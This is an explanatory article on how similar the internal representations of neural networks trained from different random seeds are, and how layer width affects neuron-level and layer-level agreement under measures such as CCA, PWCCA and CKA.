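# Network width and the similarity of representations learned from different random initializations

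## What does it mean for two networks to have the same representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that input. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

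Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, but the resulting networks usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points, and their accuracies on held-out images all fell between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. Such similar accuracies don't show whether the networks learned the same internal description of the images or different ones that work equally well. Several later studies found that networks trained this way resemble one another more as their layers get wider. How much this finding means depends on how resemblance is defined, and at least three definitions are defensible.

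The width of a layer, written N, is the number of units in it. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) counts channels, so each filter is one unit regardless of how many positions it is applied to. For transformers, the design behind today's language models, the paper takes N to be the length of the vector that carries each word fragment from layer to layer. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It fixes the initial weights and usually also the order of the training examples; *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) includes both in the term "different random seeds". A comparison "across seeds" is between networks that differ only in their seed.

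To describe a layer's representation, a researcher runs m inputs through the network and records the layer's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is the whole layer's response to one input, and each column is one unit's response to all m inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on the columns, treating each unit as a vector with m entries and the layer as the space those vectors span. In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a number at every position in the image, so the researcher must also decide how to handle positions. Li and colleagues treat each position as a separate observation, while *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) averages over positions.

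The feature kernel is the m-by-m matrix

$$K = \frac{1}{N} X X^\top ,$$

whose entry for two inputs is the inner product of their activation vectors divided by the width. It records which inputs the layer treats as alike, with no mention of which units do the work. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the undivided version as a sum of one term per unit, each term being the product of that unit's column with its own transpose. The feature kernel is therefore an average over units, and averages over many random things tend to come out the same every time. That simple fact matters a good deal for wide networks.

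### Units have no fixed order

The obvious way to compare two networks is to set unit 17 of one beside unit 17 of the other. It fails, because the numbering carries no information. In a network with a single hidden layer the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \, \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where unit j has incoming weights w, constant b and outgoing weights a, and σ is the nonlinear function. A sum comes out the same in any order. Swap two units together with their incoming and outgoing weights and every output stays exactly as it was, while two columns of X have traded places.

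Deeper networks allow the same move at every hidden layer. If P is a permutation matrix (a reordering of the units) for each layer, with the inputs and the final outputs left in their original order, then replacing the weights of layer i by

$$W_i \rightarrow P_i W_i P_{i-1}^\top, \qquad b_i \rightarrow P_i b_i$$

leaves the function unchanged, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) sets out. The left-hand factor relabels this layer's units, and the right-hand factor undoes the relabelling of the layer below. A layer of only ten units already has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

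Random initialization draws every unit in a layer from the same distribution, so nothing links a unit in one run to the unit at the same position in another. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that subtracting a representation from a copy with shuffled columns, as a naive distance does, almost never gives zero, although anyone would call the two representations identical. Any sensible comparison therefore has to ignore the order of the units, but researchers disagree about what other differences it should ignore.

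### Three standards of sameness

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, treats two representations as equivalent under a chosen group of transformations if some member of the group turns one into the other. Three groups matter here.

The strictest standard requires single units to match. Network Y has the same representation as network X if Y = XΠ for some permutation Π, so that each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds identically to every input. The reason to be this strict is the nonlinearity. Godfrey and colleagues worked out, for several nonlinearities, which linear maps applied before the nonlinearity can be reproduced by a linear map after it. For ReLU, only permutations combined with positive rescalings of single units qualify, which rules out rotations. They checked this on a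 small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They applied a random transformation to one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The network lost far less accuracy after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation. The individual units of a ReLU layer are therefore more than an arbitrary choice of axes. This is also the standard that matters to anyone who studies what a single neuron responds to and hopes to find the same neuron in the next training run.

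A looser standard allows matching up to rotation, meaning Y = XQ for some orthogonal matrix Q. This covers rotations, reflections and, as a special case, permutations. A rotation mixes the units but keeps every distance and angle between inputs. It also leaves the feature kernel unchanged, since YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. For layers of equal width the converse also holds, so "the same up to rotation" and "the same feature kernel" are equivalent. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) defend this standard in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* with an argument about training. Initial weights usually come from a distribution with no preferred direction. In that case, a fixed rotation of a layer's activations, unlike an arbitrary linear map, leaves the distribution of possible training histories unchanged.

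The loosest of the three accepts any invertible linear map: Y = XA, where A may stretch some directions and squash others as well as rotate. Raghu and colleagues had argued for this one. The next layer begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, and that matrix could absorb the inverse of A, so whatever a later layer can compute from X it can also compute from XA. Kornblith and colleagues grant the point about what a network could compute and object on the grounds of how networks learn. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes the fastest progress along directions in which the activations vary most, so a stretched representation is not equivalent to the original while training is still going on. (There is a cruder trouble as well: once a layer has as many units as there are test inputs, a linear map can match almost anything to anything.)

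Every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is an invertible linear one, so two networks that pass a strict test also pass the looser ones. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders its measures by strictness, from matched units through rigid rotation to an unrestricted linear fit. Both arguments above seem sound, but they do not settle on one standard, because a ReLU layer has preferred axes in what it can compute while its random initial weights have none.

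### The measures

Below, each column of X and Y is mean-centered, x and y with subscripts are single columns, and p is the width of the narrower layer.

Unit correlation is ordinary correlation between one unit in each network:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\langle x_i, y_j \rangle}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert y_j \rVert}.$$

Li and colleagues compute the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the other, then pair the units in one of two ways. A matching gives every unit its own partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations. A semi-matching pairs each unit of the first network with the unit in the second that correlates with it most, even if several units share a partner. The average correlation over the pairs tests the single-unit standard, except that correlation does not depend on scale, so a unit and a copy of it with activations three times as large count as a perfect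 match.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for matching directions instead of matching units. It finds the weighted combination of X's columns and the weighted combination of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w,\,v} \ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\, Yv), \qquad \text{with } Xw \text{ and } Yv \text{ orthogonal to all earlier ones.}$$

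The usual CCA score is the mean of the p canonical correlations. An invertible linear map doesn't change which linear combinations of neurons are available, so CCA tests the loosest standard. It weights each direction equally, whether it accounts for half of the layer's activity or a thousandth.

Two variants try to repair this. SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, first discards the directions of low variance, keeping just enough of them to explain 99 percent of the total, and then runs CCA on what remains. Their reason was that much of a layer looks like noise: in one 512-unit layer, the 25 most important directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set. SVCCA therefore tests the linear-map standard within the high-variance part of the layer. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions and takes a weighted average of their correlations,

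$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert \langle h_i, x_j \rangle \rvert ,$$

where h is the i-th canonical direction in X, scaled to unit length, so that its weight grows with how much of the units' activity lies along it. Two layers related by an invertible linear map still score a perfect 1, since every correlation in the average is 1. Short of that, the score depends on which network supplies the weights, and even a rotation can shift it a little. (The table in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues also lists PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the units, which cannot be right: the sum over j is the same in any order.)

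Centered kernel alignment (CKA) goes through the feature kernel. It treats the two kernels as long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them. In its linear form, the one in most use here, this comes to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where the F marks the square root of the sum of squared entries. The division by N in the kernels cancels. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and tests the rotation standard, with an allowance for rescaling the whole layer at once. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote it in a form that shows how it differs from CCA. Let u and v be the principal directions of the two representations, taken as vectors over the inputs, and λ and μ the amounts of variance along them. Then

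$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}} .$$

CCA and linear CKA both measure similarity using the overlaps between the principal components of two networks' activations. CCA weights all the overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the variances its two components explain, so a few high-variance components can determine most of the CKA score.

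Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing all of these measures by training ten architecturally identical networks from different starting points and checking whether each layer in one network is most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. For a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for PWCCA and 1.4 percent for mean CCA. Every measure did tolerably well on transformers, so the ranking is not universal. The test also assumes that corresponding layers should match best, which is reasonable but is part of what we want to find out. The choice of measure remains unsettled, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as the subject of a growing literature.

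### A worked example

Let network A have two units, a₁ and a₂, uncorrelated and of equal variance. Network B is A rotated by 45 degrees:

$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Each unit of B is an even mixture of both units of A, so no unit in B correlates with a unit in A by more than 1/√2, or about 0.71. Someone comparing single neurons would conclude that the networks are loosely similar at best. But the kernels are identical, because the cross terms cancel when b₁b₁ᵀ and b₂b₂ᵀ are added, so CKA is 1. CCA is also 1, because a linear map recovers a₁ and a₂ exactly.

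Network C is A with the first unit stretched threefold and nothing else changed. Its units correlate perfectly with those of A, and CCA is again 1. For CKA, scale A so that XᵀX is the identity. Then YᵀX has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 9 and 1, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9 + 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{81 + 1}} \approx 0.78 .$$

C doesn't quite fit the scale from strict to loose. It passes the unit-by-unit test, which allows for differences in scale, but fails the supposedly looser test by rotation. This can happen in ReLU networks, where tripling a unit's incoming weights and constant and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes the feature kernel but leaves the function exactly the same.

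Networks D and E show the opposite failure. Each has a strong unit and a weak unit, and the strong unit's standard deviation is ten times the weak unit's. The strong units are identical in the two networks, but the weak units are unrelated to each other or to the strong ones.

| Pair | Unit correlation (mean of best matching) | CCA (mean) | SVCCA (99%) | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
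| A and B: rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C: one unit stretched threefold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| D and E: only the strong unit shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

CKA is nearly 1 even though half of what D represents is absent from E. SVCCA is 1 for a different reason. The strong unit carries 99.01 percent of the variance, just over the cutoff, so SVCCA discards the weak unit before the comparison. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the weak unit matters to the network's output, and none of these formulas includes the output. A report that two networks are "90 percent similar" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

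### Three claims about width

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* combines several findings when it states that representations can be similar across random initializations, widths and architectures. Width alone involves three distinct claims, and each needs a different experiment.

1. Wide networks agree more across seeds. To test this, train several networks at each width, compare those of equal width with one another, and see whether the similarity rises as the layers grow. Morcos and colleagues first reported that it does, for convolutional networks under PWCCA.
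2. Networks of growing width approach one limit. Here the comparison runs between widths. Vyas and colleagues look for differences between successive widths that shrink, and for narrow networks that draw steadily closer to the widest one trained, which stands in for an infinitely wide network.
3. What the networks agree on was learned. This needs a comparison with the same networks before training.

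Networks trained from different seeds can agree at every width without approaching a limit as width grows. Ten networks of width 500 could agree closely with one another, and so could ten of width 5,000, while the two groups represent the inputs differently. Kornblith and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they found that their networks generally resembled others of the same width more than they resembled the widest network in the experiment. An average over seeds can also approach a limit while the individual networks still differ from one another, and some of the kernels that Vyas and colleagues compare are averages of this kind. If each individual network approaches the same limit, then agreement across seeds follows, since two representations that are both close to a third must be close to each other.

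Similarity between trained networks does not by itself show that training produced it, because untrained networks can also be similar. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much randomly initialized networks agree, before any training, on which inputs are close to each other. The overlap between two seeds of the same vision architecture ranged from 0.72 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.83. For language models, it ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. The architecture and the inputs had therefore already determined much of the local geometry. Training then changed that geometry, and the overlap between a trained language model and an untrained one fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found, using CKA, that trained image networks resemble each other much more than they resemble untrained ones.

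In those experiments, the similarity between trained networks did not come only from the geometry they shared before training, but this is not true of every wide network. Under some choices of how initial weights and learning rates scale with width, a very wide network can fit its training data while its hidden layers barely change (the lazy regime). Two such networks would be similar after training for the same reason they were similar before it.

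## Do individual neurons match across seeds, and does width help?

Researchers first looked for the strictest kind of agreement, in which each neuron in one network has a counterpart in another. In 2015, Li and colleagues searched for such counterparts among four networks based on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They trained the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the correlation between units across the validation images in each of the five convolutional layers.

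Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but the worst-matched neurons in the first layer reached a correlation of only about 0.3, even when each was paired with its best match in the other network. The share of neurons with no match above 0.5 grew steeply towards the middle of the network.

| Layer | Channels | Units with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
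| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

(The paper also names conv5, going by average correlation, as one of the two best-matched layers, which is hard to square with the last row.)

The table doesn't show whether wider layers match worse, because width and position in the network change together in this design. Position clearly matters, because conv2 and conv5 have the same number of channels but the unmatched share is twice as large in conv5, and the two 384-channel layers differ by 29 points. Li and colleagues used one set of layer sizes throughout and left other sizes to future work, so their numbers give a baseline for single-neuron agreement but no evidence about width.

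Li and colleagues paired units using two rules, one that allowed shared partners and one that forced one-to-one matches. The rules usually chose the same partner for units that had a strong counterpart. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same features. If one network covers the variation among human faces with six filters and another with five, one-to-one matching will give one of the six a nearly unrelated partner, even though both networks cover the same range of faces.

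They therefore dropped the one-to-one rule and predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, which shows how many units each prediction needs. On average, this was 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. The sparse map for conv2 was almost as accurate as an unrestricted one (a squared error of 0.392 against 0.372), while in conv1 sparsity increased the error more (0.235 against 0.170). The heaviest penalty gave a squared error of about 0.5 in every layer, presumably the error of a map that predicts almost nothing.

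The three later layers had high errors even without a penalty, from 0.43 to 0.48. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations really differed there or the fitting had failed. There is some reason to suspect the fitting, because a light penalty *lowered* the error in conv4 from 0.478 to 0.423. An unpenalized map can do everything a penalized one can, so the unpenalized maps had either not finished training or had overfitted. Li and colleagues concluded that units in different networks span the same small subspaces but use different basis vectors within them. The sparse maps support this well for the first two layers but provide little evidence about the rest.

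### Matching groups of neurons

In 2018, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of matching small groups into an exact definition. Take a set of neurons X in one network and a set Y in the other, and write z for a neuron's activations over all test inputs. The two sets match, within a tolerance ε, if

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x, \mathrm{span}(z_Y)) \le \varepsilon \lVert z_x \rVert \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

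and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. In words, a weighted sum of the neurons in Y must reproduce each neuron in X to within a fraction ε of its length, and vice versa. With ε at 0.5, for instance, the group on the other side must account for at least 75 percent of each neuron's squared activation.

The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has one largest match, which Wang and colleagues call the maximum match. The fraction of all neurons in it measures how much the two layers share. A simple match is one that does not break up into smaller matches, and its size shows how fine-grained the agreement is. Networks whose neurons correspond one to one have simple matches with a single neuron on each side. In the earlier example of networks A and B, rotating a two-unit layer by 45 degrees gives a simple match with two neurons on each side, and there is no smaller match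 for any ε below 0.7.

An algorithm finds the maximum match by starting with all the neurons in both layers and deleting any that the other layer's remaining neurons cannot reproduce. Each deletion leaves fewer neurons for reproducing those in the other layer, so the algorithm repeats until it finds no more to delete.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each experiment, using VGG (a plain stack of convolutional layers) and ResNet (a design in which each block adds its output to its input) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the maximum match was very small, and in the deeper networks it was close to zero. It was larger in layers near the input and the output. Wang and colleagues attributed this to constraints that would produce agreement anyway, since the first layers process the same images through filters with few parameters and accurate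 networks must agree on the final labels. Even in those layers, few of the simple matches were small, so neurons mostly matched in large groups rather than individually or in small groups.

Wang and colleagues found much less similarity than Li and colleagues did, probably in part because of the test they used. A neuron that falls outside the tolerance is excluded completely, and each exclusion can cause others. The score also weights all neurons equally, however little they affect the output. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different things or subspace matching was the wrong measure. They also did not vary width, and used the standard arrangement of layers with between 64 and 512 channels.

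### Averaging the weights of two networks

The first evidence about width came from a less direct test, which averages the corresponding weights of two trained networks. The averaged network is usually useless, because the units of the two networks are in unrelated orders. But if the two networks contained the same neurons in a different order, we could reorder the units of one to match the other, and the average would be nearly the same as either network.

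The usual measure of success is the loss barrier. Let θ with subscripts A and B stand for the weights of the two networks, π for a relabelling of the hidden units, and L for the loss (the error that training reduces). Then

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\,\pi(\theta_B)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

If the barrier is close to zero, every mixture of the two sets of weights works about as well as the originals, and the networks are called linearly mode connected. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that almost any two sufficiently wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are linearly mode connected for some relabelling of their neurons.

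*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents practical methods for finding the relabelling. Trying every ordering of the units is infeasible, since a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3,498 possible orderings. One method pairs units whose activations agree, much as Li and colleagues did. Another uses only the weights, so it needs no data. It finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then repeats this for other layers until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes and worked about as well as matching activations.

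On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, relabelling removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10 the result depended on width. Ainsworth and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at several widths and found no linear connectivity at the standard width. The barrier after relabelling fell as the layers widened, reaching zero for ResNet-20. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) gives the required widths as 32 times the standard for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. On ImageNet, relabelling cut the barrier by 67 percent, and Ainsworth and colleagues guessed that a wider network would remove the rest.

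When a search finds no good relabelling for a narrow network, one may still exist, because the search covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. However, no relabelling can connect certain sets of weights constructed by hand, so the effect comes from the training procedure as well as the architecture.

Later work gives some reason for caution. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports that the method loses much more performance than Ainsworth and colleagues found. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* raises a more basic problem. If three networks really had the same neurons, one relabelling of the first should align it with both of the others, but the existing evidence showed only that each pair has some relabelling that works, possibly a different one for each pair. When the paper tested mixtures of three networks,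 the barriers did fall with width, which is the first sign that a common relabelling might exist for wide networks.

### Why wide networks average well

A barrier that falls with width has at least two possible explanations, so it does not by itself show that neurons in wide networks match. The neurons may become more alike as the layers widen, or averaging may harm wide networks less for some other reason, even if their neurons are no more alike than those in narrow networks.

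Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, separated the two by measuring neuron agreement directly, alongside the barrier. For each layer they found the pairing p that maximizes

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_i,\, y_{p(i)}\big),$$

where x and y are the activations of single neurons in the two networks, and averaged the result over all the layers. A perfect match would score 1. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, from the standard width up to 32 times that width.

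The barrier after relabelling fell with width, as others had found, but neuron agreement stayed nearly constant and well below 1. This is the most direct evidence available on whether width helps individual neurons match, and it shows that width doesn't help in this architecture. A wider layer also gives each neuron more candidates to pair with, which should slightly raise the best available correlation, so the flat curve if anything overstates the benefit of width. However, averaging over layers could hide an improvement in one layer and a decline in another.

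Two controls support the second explanation of the falling barrier. Brown and colleagues averaged the same pairs of networks without relabelling anything, so that neurons were paired arbitrarily, and this barrier also fell considerably with width. An earlier study by Jordan and colleagues missed this effect because it did not recompute the statistics for batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's activations, after averaging. Brown and colleagues then averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The random network had learned nothing that could be matched, but the damage again shrank as width grew. Wide networks are therefore robust to a lot of noise in their weights, and another trained network can serve as that noise.

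Ito and colleagues followed this up with much wider networks than usual and worked out how averaging can succeed without relabelling. Suppose that only a small part of each layer is active, and that the active units in one network mostly have different numbers from the active units in the other. Let a and b be the two networks' inputs to a ReLU layer. Wherever a is large, b is near zero, and the other way round, so

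$$\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(b).$$

The next layer multiplies this by the averaged weights. Writing z for each network's own activations,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W_a + W_b)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(z_a + z_b) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(W_a z_a + W_b z_b + W_a z_b + W_b z_a\big).$$

The last two terms apply one network's weights to the other network's activations. If these terms are small, the layer computes roughly a scaled-down sum of what the two networks compute separately. This happens at each layer, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two originals. Its outputs shrink by half at every layer, which leaves the predicted class unchanged but affects the loss. Ito and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the outputs before measuring the loss barrier.

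Their measurements fit this account. As width grew, most units became nearly inactive, and the active units of the two networks overlapped less. The cross terms also shrank relative to the others in every layer except the input. At the largest widths, relabelling made no consistent difference to how much accuracy the averaged network lost, in percentage points:

| Network and width | Dataset | Loss of accuracy, no relabelling | Loss of accuracy, relabelled |
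|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16× | MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected, 16× | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11, 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20, 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Relabelling helped only on MNIST. In the other three rows the average was better without it, although the spread is wide. Accuracy also stayed high when Ito and colleagues shuffled the neurons at random before averaging, so high accuracy after averaging can't show that the neurons match.

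Ito and colleagues' comparison can't show that neurons fail to match, either, because it matched active units by their position in the layer. If active units were rare, two networks with the same neurons in different random orders would also have few active units in the same positions. The case against better-matched neurons therefore rests on the correlations that Brown and colleagues measured. Whether the side-by-side account holds also depends on how the networks were trained. Ito and colleagues mostly used strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. With a penalty 30 times weaker, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 no longer averaged well, and the cross terms no longer vanished.

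### Untrained networks and frozen layers

Brown and colleagues also compared neurons in untrained networks. At every width except the narrowest, neurons matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones.

One explanation is that initialization draws all the first-layer neurons from the same distribution, so in a large enough sample most neurons will have a near neighbour in any other large sample. Wang and colleagues gave much the same explanation for finding some similarity between untrained networks under subspace matching. Training then moves the neurons away from that distribution, but not necessarily to the same places in both networks. Brown and colleagues take it as obvious that infinitely wide networks would have matching neurons, because an infinite sample leaves nothing random in the initialization, but the flat curve suggests that layers 32 times the standard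 width are still very far from that limit.

Rotating a layer gives a different set of neurons, and some sets work much better than others. The experiment by Godfrey and colleagues is evidence of this, and Brown and colleagues got a stronger result with another small convolutional network. They rotated the first layer at random, froze it, and retrained everything above it, then did the same to each later layer in turn. The final error was about as bad as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Still, many different sets of neurons work equally well, and the seed determines which one a network ends up with.

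Much of that decision appears to happen early in the network. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from a new random start. Freezing only two blocks significantly raised neuron agreement in the later layers, in ConvNeXt networks (a newer convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet. When they repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 at 4 and 8 times the standard width, neuron agreement hardly differed between the two widths, so doubling the width had less effect than sharing two early blocks.

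### More shared features in different neurons

Wider networks trained from different seeds may still have more features in common than narrower ones do, even if they distribute those features differently over their neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) shows this in networks small enough to check. The task has 64 known features, and the networks have only 8, 16 or 32 neurons, so each network must either leave features out or store several in overlapping combinations of neurons, known as superposition.

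As width increased, networks from different seeds had more features in common because each had room for more. At 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, but each arranged the shared features across its neurons differently. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a larger set, was then trained on each network. At widths 16 and 32, these directions matched across seeds far better than the neurons did, and at 32 the match approached the maximum possible. At width 8, they matched worse than the neurons, probably because the two networks shared so few features.

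In this toy setting, greater width makes networks trained from different seeds more similar in what they represent, but not in which neurons represent it. Real networks have no known list of true features, so nobody can run the same check on them directly.

### Neurons in language models

Most of the work above concerns image classifiers with ReLU layers. For language models, the usual method comes from a 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues of GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. In a large layer, a neuron may correlate quite well with a neuron in the other model by luck, or because the two layers hold the same information along different axes. To correct for this, the method multiplies the other model's layer by a random matrix, which mixes its neurons together, and finds the neuron's best correlation with the mixed version. It then subtracts this from the neuron's best correlation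 with the original layer to measure how much the match depends on individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) calls a neuron universal if this difference is above 0.5, and tracks such neurons across five GPT-2 Small models at three stages of training. All five models are the same size, so the results don't show whether width has an effect.

The largest study of neuron agreement and model size is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026). They compared neurons between language models of roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), running each pair of models on the same 10 million or so word fragments. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's most highly correlated partner anywhere in the opposite model. The number of matches R followed a power law in the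 number of neurons x,

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total, so a neuron picked at random is less likely to have a counterpart. With an exponent of 0.6, going from 40 thousand neurons to 2 million multiplies the matches by about ten and cuts their share to about a fifth of what it was. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

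Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share of matched neurons to competition among features for a limited number of neurons. Their model ranks features by how much each one reduces the loss, with importance falling as a power of rank. The most important features get neurons mostly to themselves, and these neurons recur across models because the data contain the same important features. Less important features are mixed together in ways that differ between networks. As the network grows, the number of clean neurons increases more slowly than the number of mixed ones. Consistent with this model, matched neurons responded to narrower and more coherent sets of inputs in larger models, while unmatched neurons remained less selective. The model assumes that features outnumber neurons at every network size, so its argument for a falling share would not apply to a network with enough neurons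 for every feature.

Untrained versions of the same models had very few matches at any size. Brown and colleagues found that untrained networks match *better* than trained ones, but they used a different measure. They forced every neuron into a pair and averaged the correlations, and that average can be high if most neurons are fairly alike. Here, a match requires two neurons to be each other's best match, so they must stand out from the rest, which random neurons seldom do.

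The power law is also only indirect evidence about seeds. Dravid and colleagues paired models from different families, which differ in training data and design as well as in their random starting weights. Bigger models in these families have more layers as well as wider ones, and x counts the neurons in all of them. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be mutual best partners even if they are only weakly correlated. None of these language-model studies trained the same transformer from several seeds at several widths with depth and data held fixed, which would be needed to test the effect of width itself.

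## Do wider networks agree more at the level of whole layers?

Brown and colleagues found that making a ResNet-20 up to 32 times wider did not improve the match between individual neurons in networks trained from different initializations. Whole layers could still become more alike, because two layers can have the same feature kernel without having a single neuron in common. The claim that they do rests mainly on two experiments with small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues published the first in 2018, and Kornblith and colleagues the second in 2019, using a different similarity measure and a different way of widening the network.

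| | Morcos and colleagues | Kornblith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 11, growing from 64 to 512 filters | 8, all with the same number of channels |
| How width varied | every layer multiplied by one of 13 factors, from 0.25 to 7 | one number set the width of every layer |
| Networks per width | 5 | 10 |
| Measure | PWCCA | linear CKA |
| Layers compared | the last one, using 128 filters | all |
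| Images used for the comparison | training set | test set |

### The 2018 experiment

Morcos and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They used a learning rate, which sets the overall step size, of 0.001 for every width. They computed the PWCCA distance (one minus the PWCCA score) between each pair of networks of the same width. This distance fell from about 0.47 to about 0.28 as the networks widened.

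In the same comparison before training, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 as width increased, then levelled off. Most of the effect of width therefore appeared during training. This control shows that PWCCA does not simply give any two wide layers a high score. The control is imperfect because training also changes how a layer's variance is spread over its directions, which affects PWCCA.

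Cosine and Euclidean distance showed no relationship with width. Both depend on the order of the units, so the lack of a trend doesn't count against the PWCCA result.

The final layer had 128 filters in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. CCA scores depend on the number of units compared, so Morcos and colleagues drew 128 filters at random from each network. This was the entire layer in the narrowest networks and under 4 percent of it in the widest. They argue that the sampling should, if anything, make the wide networks look less similar than they are.

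A small calculation supports them. Two copies of the widest network with their filters shuffled should count as identical under any sensible measure. But random samples of 128 filters from each copy would share only four or five filters on average (128²/3,584 ≈ 4.6). If every filter did something different, the two copies would look almost unrelated.

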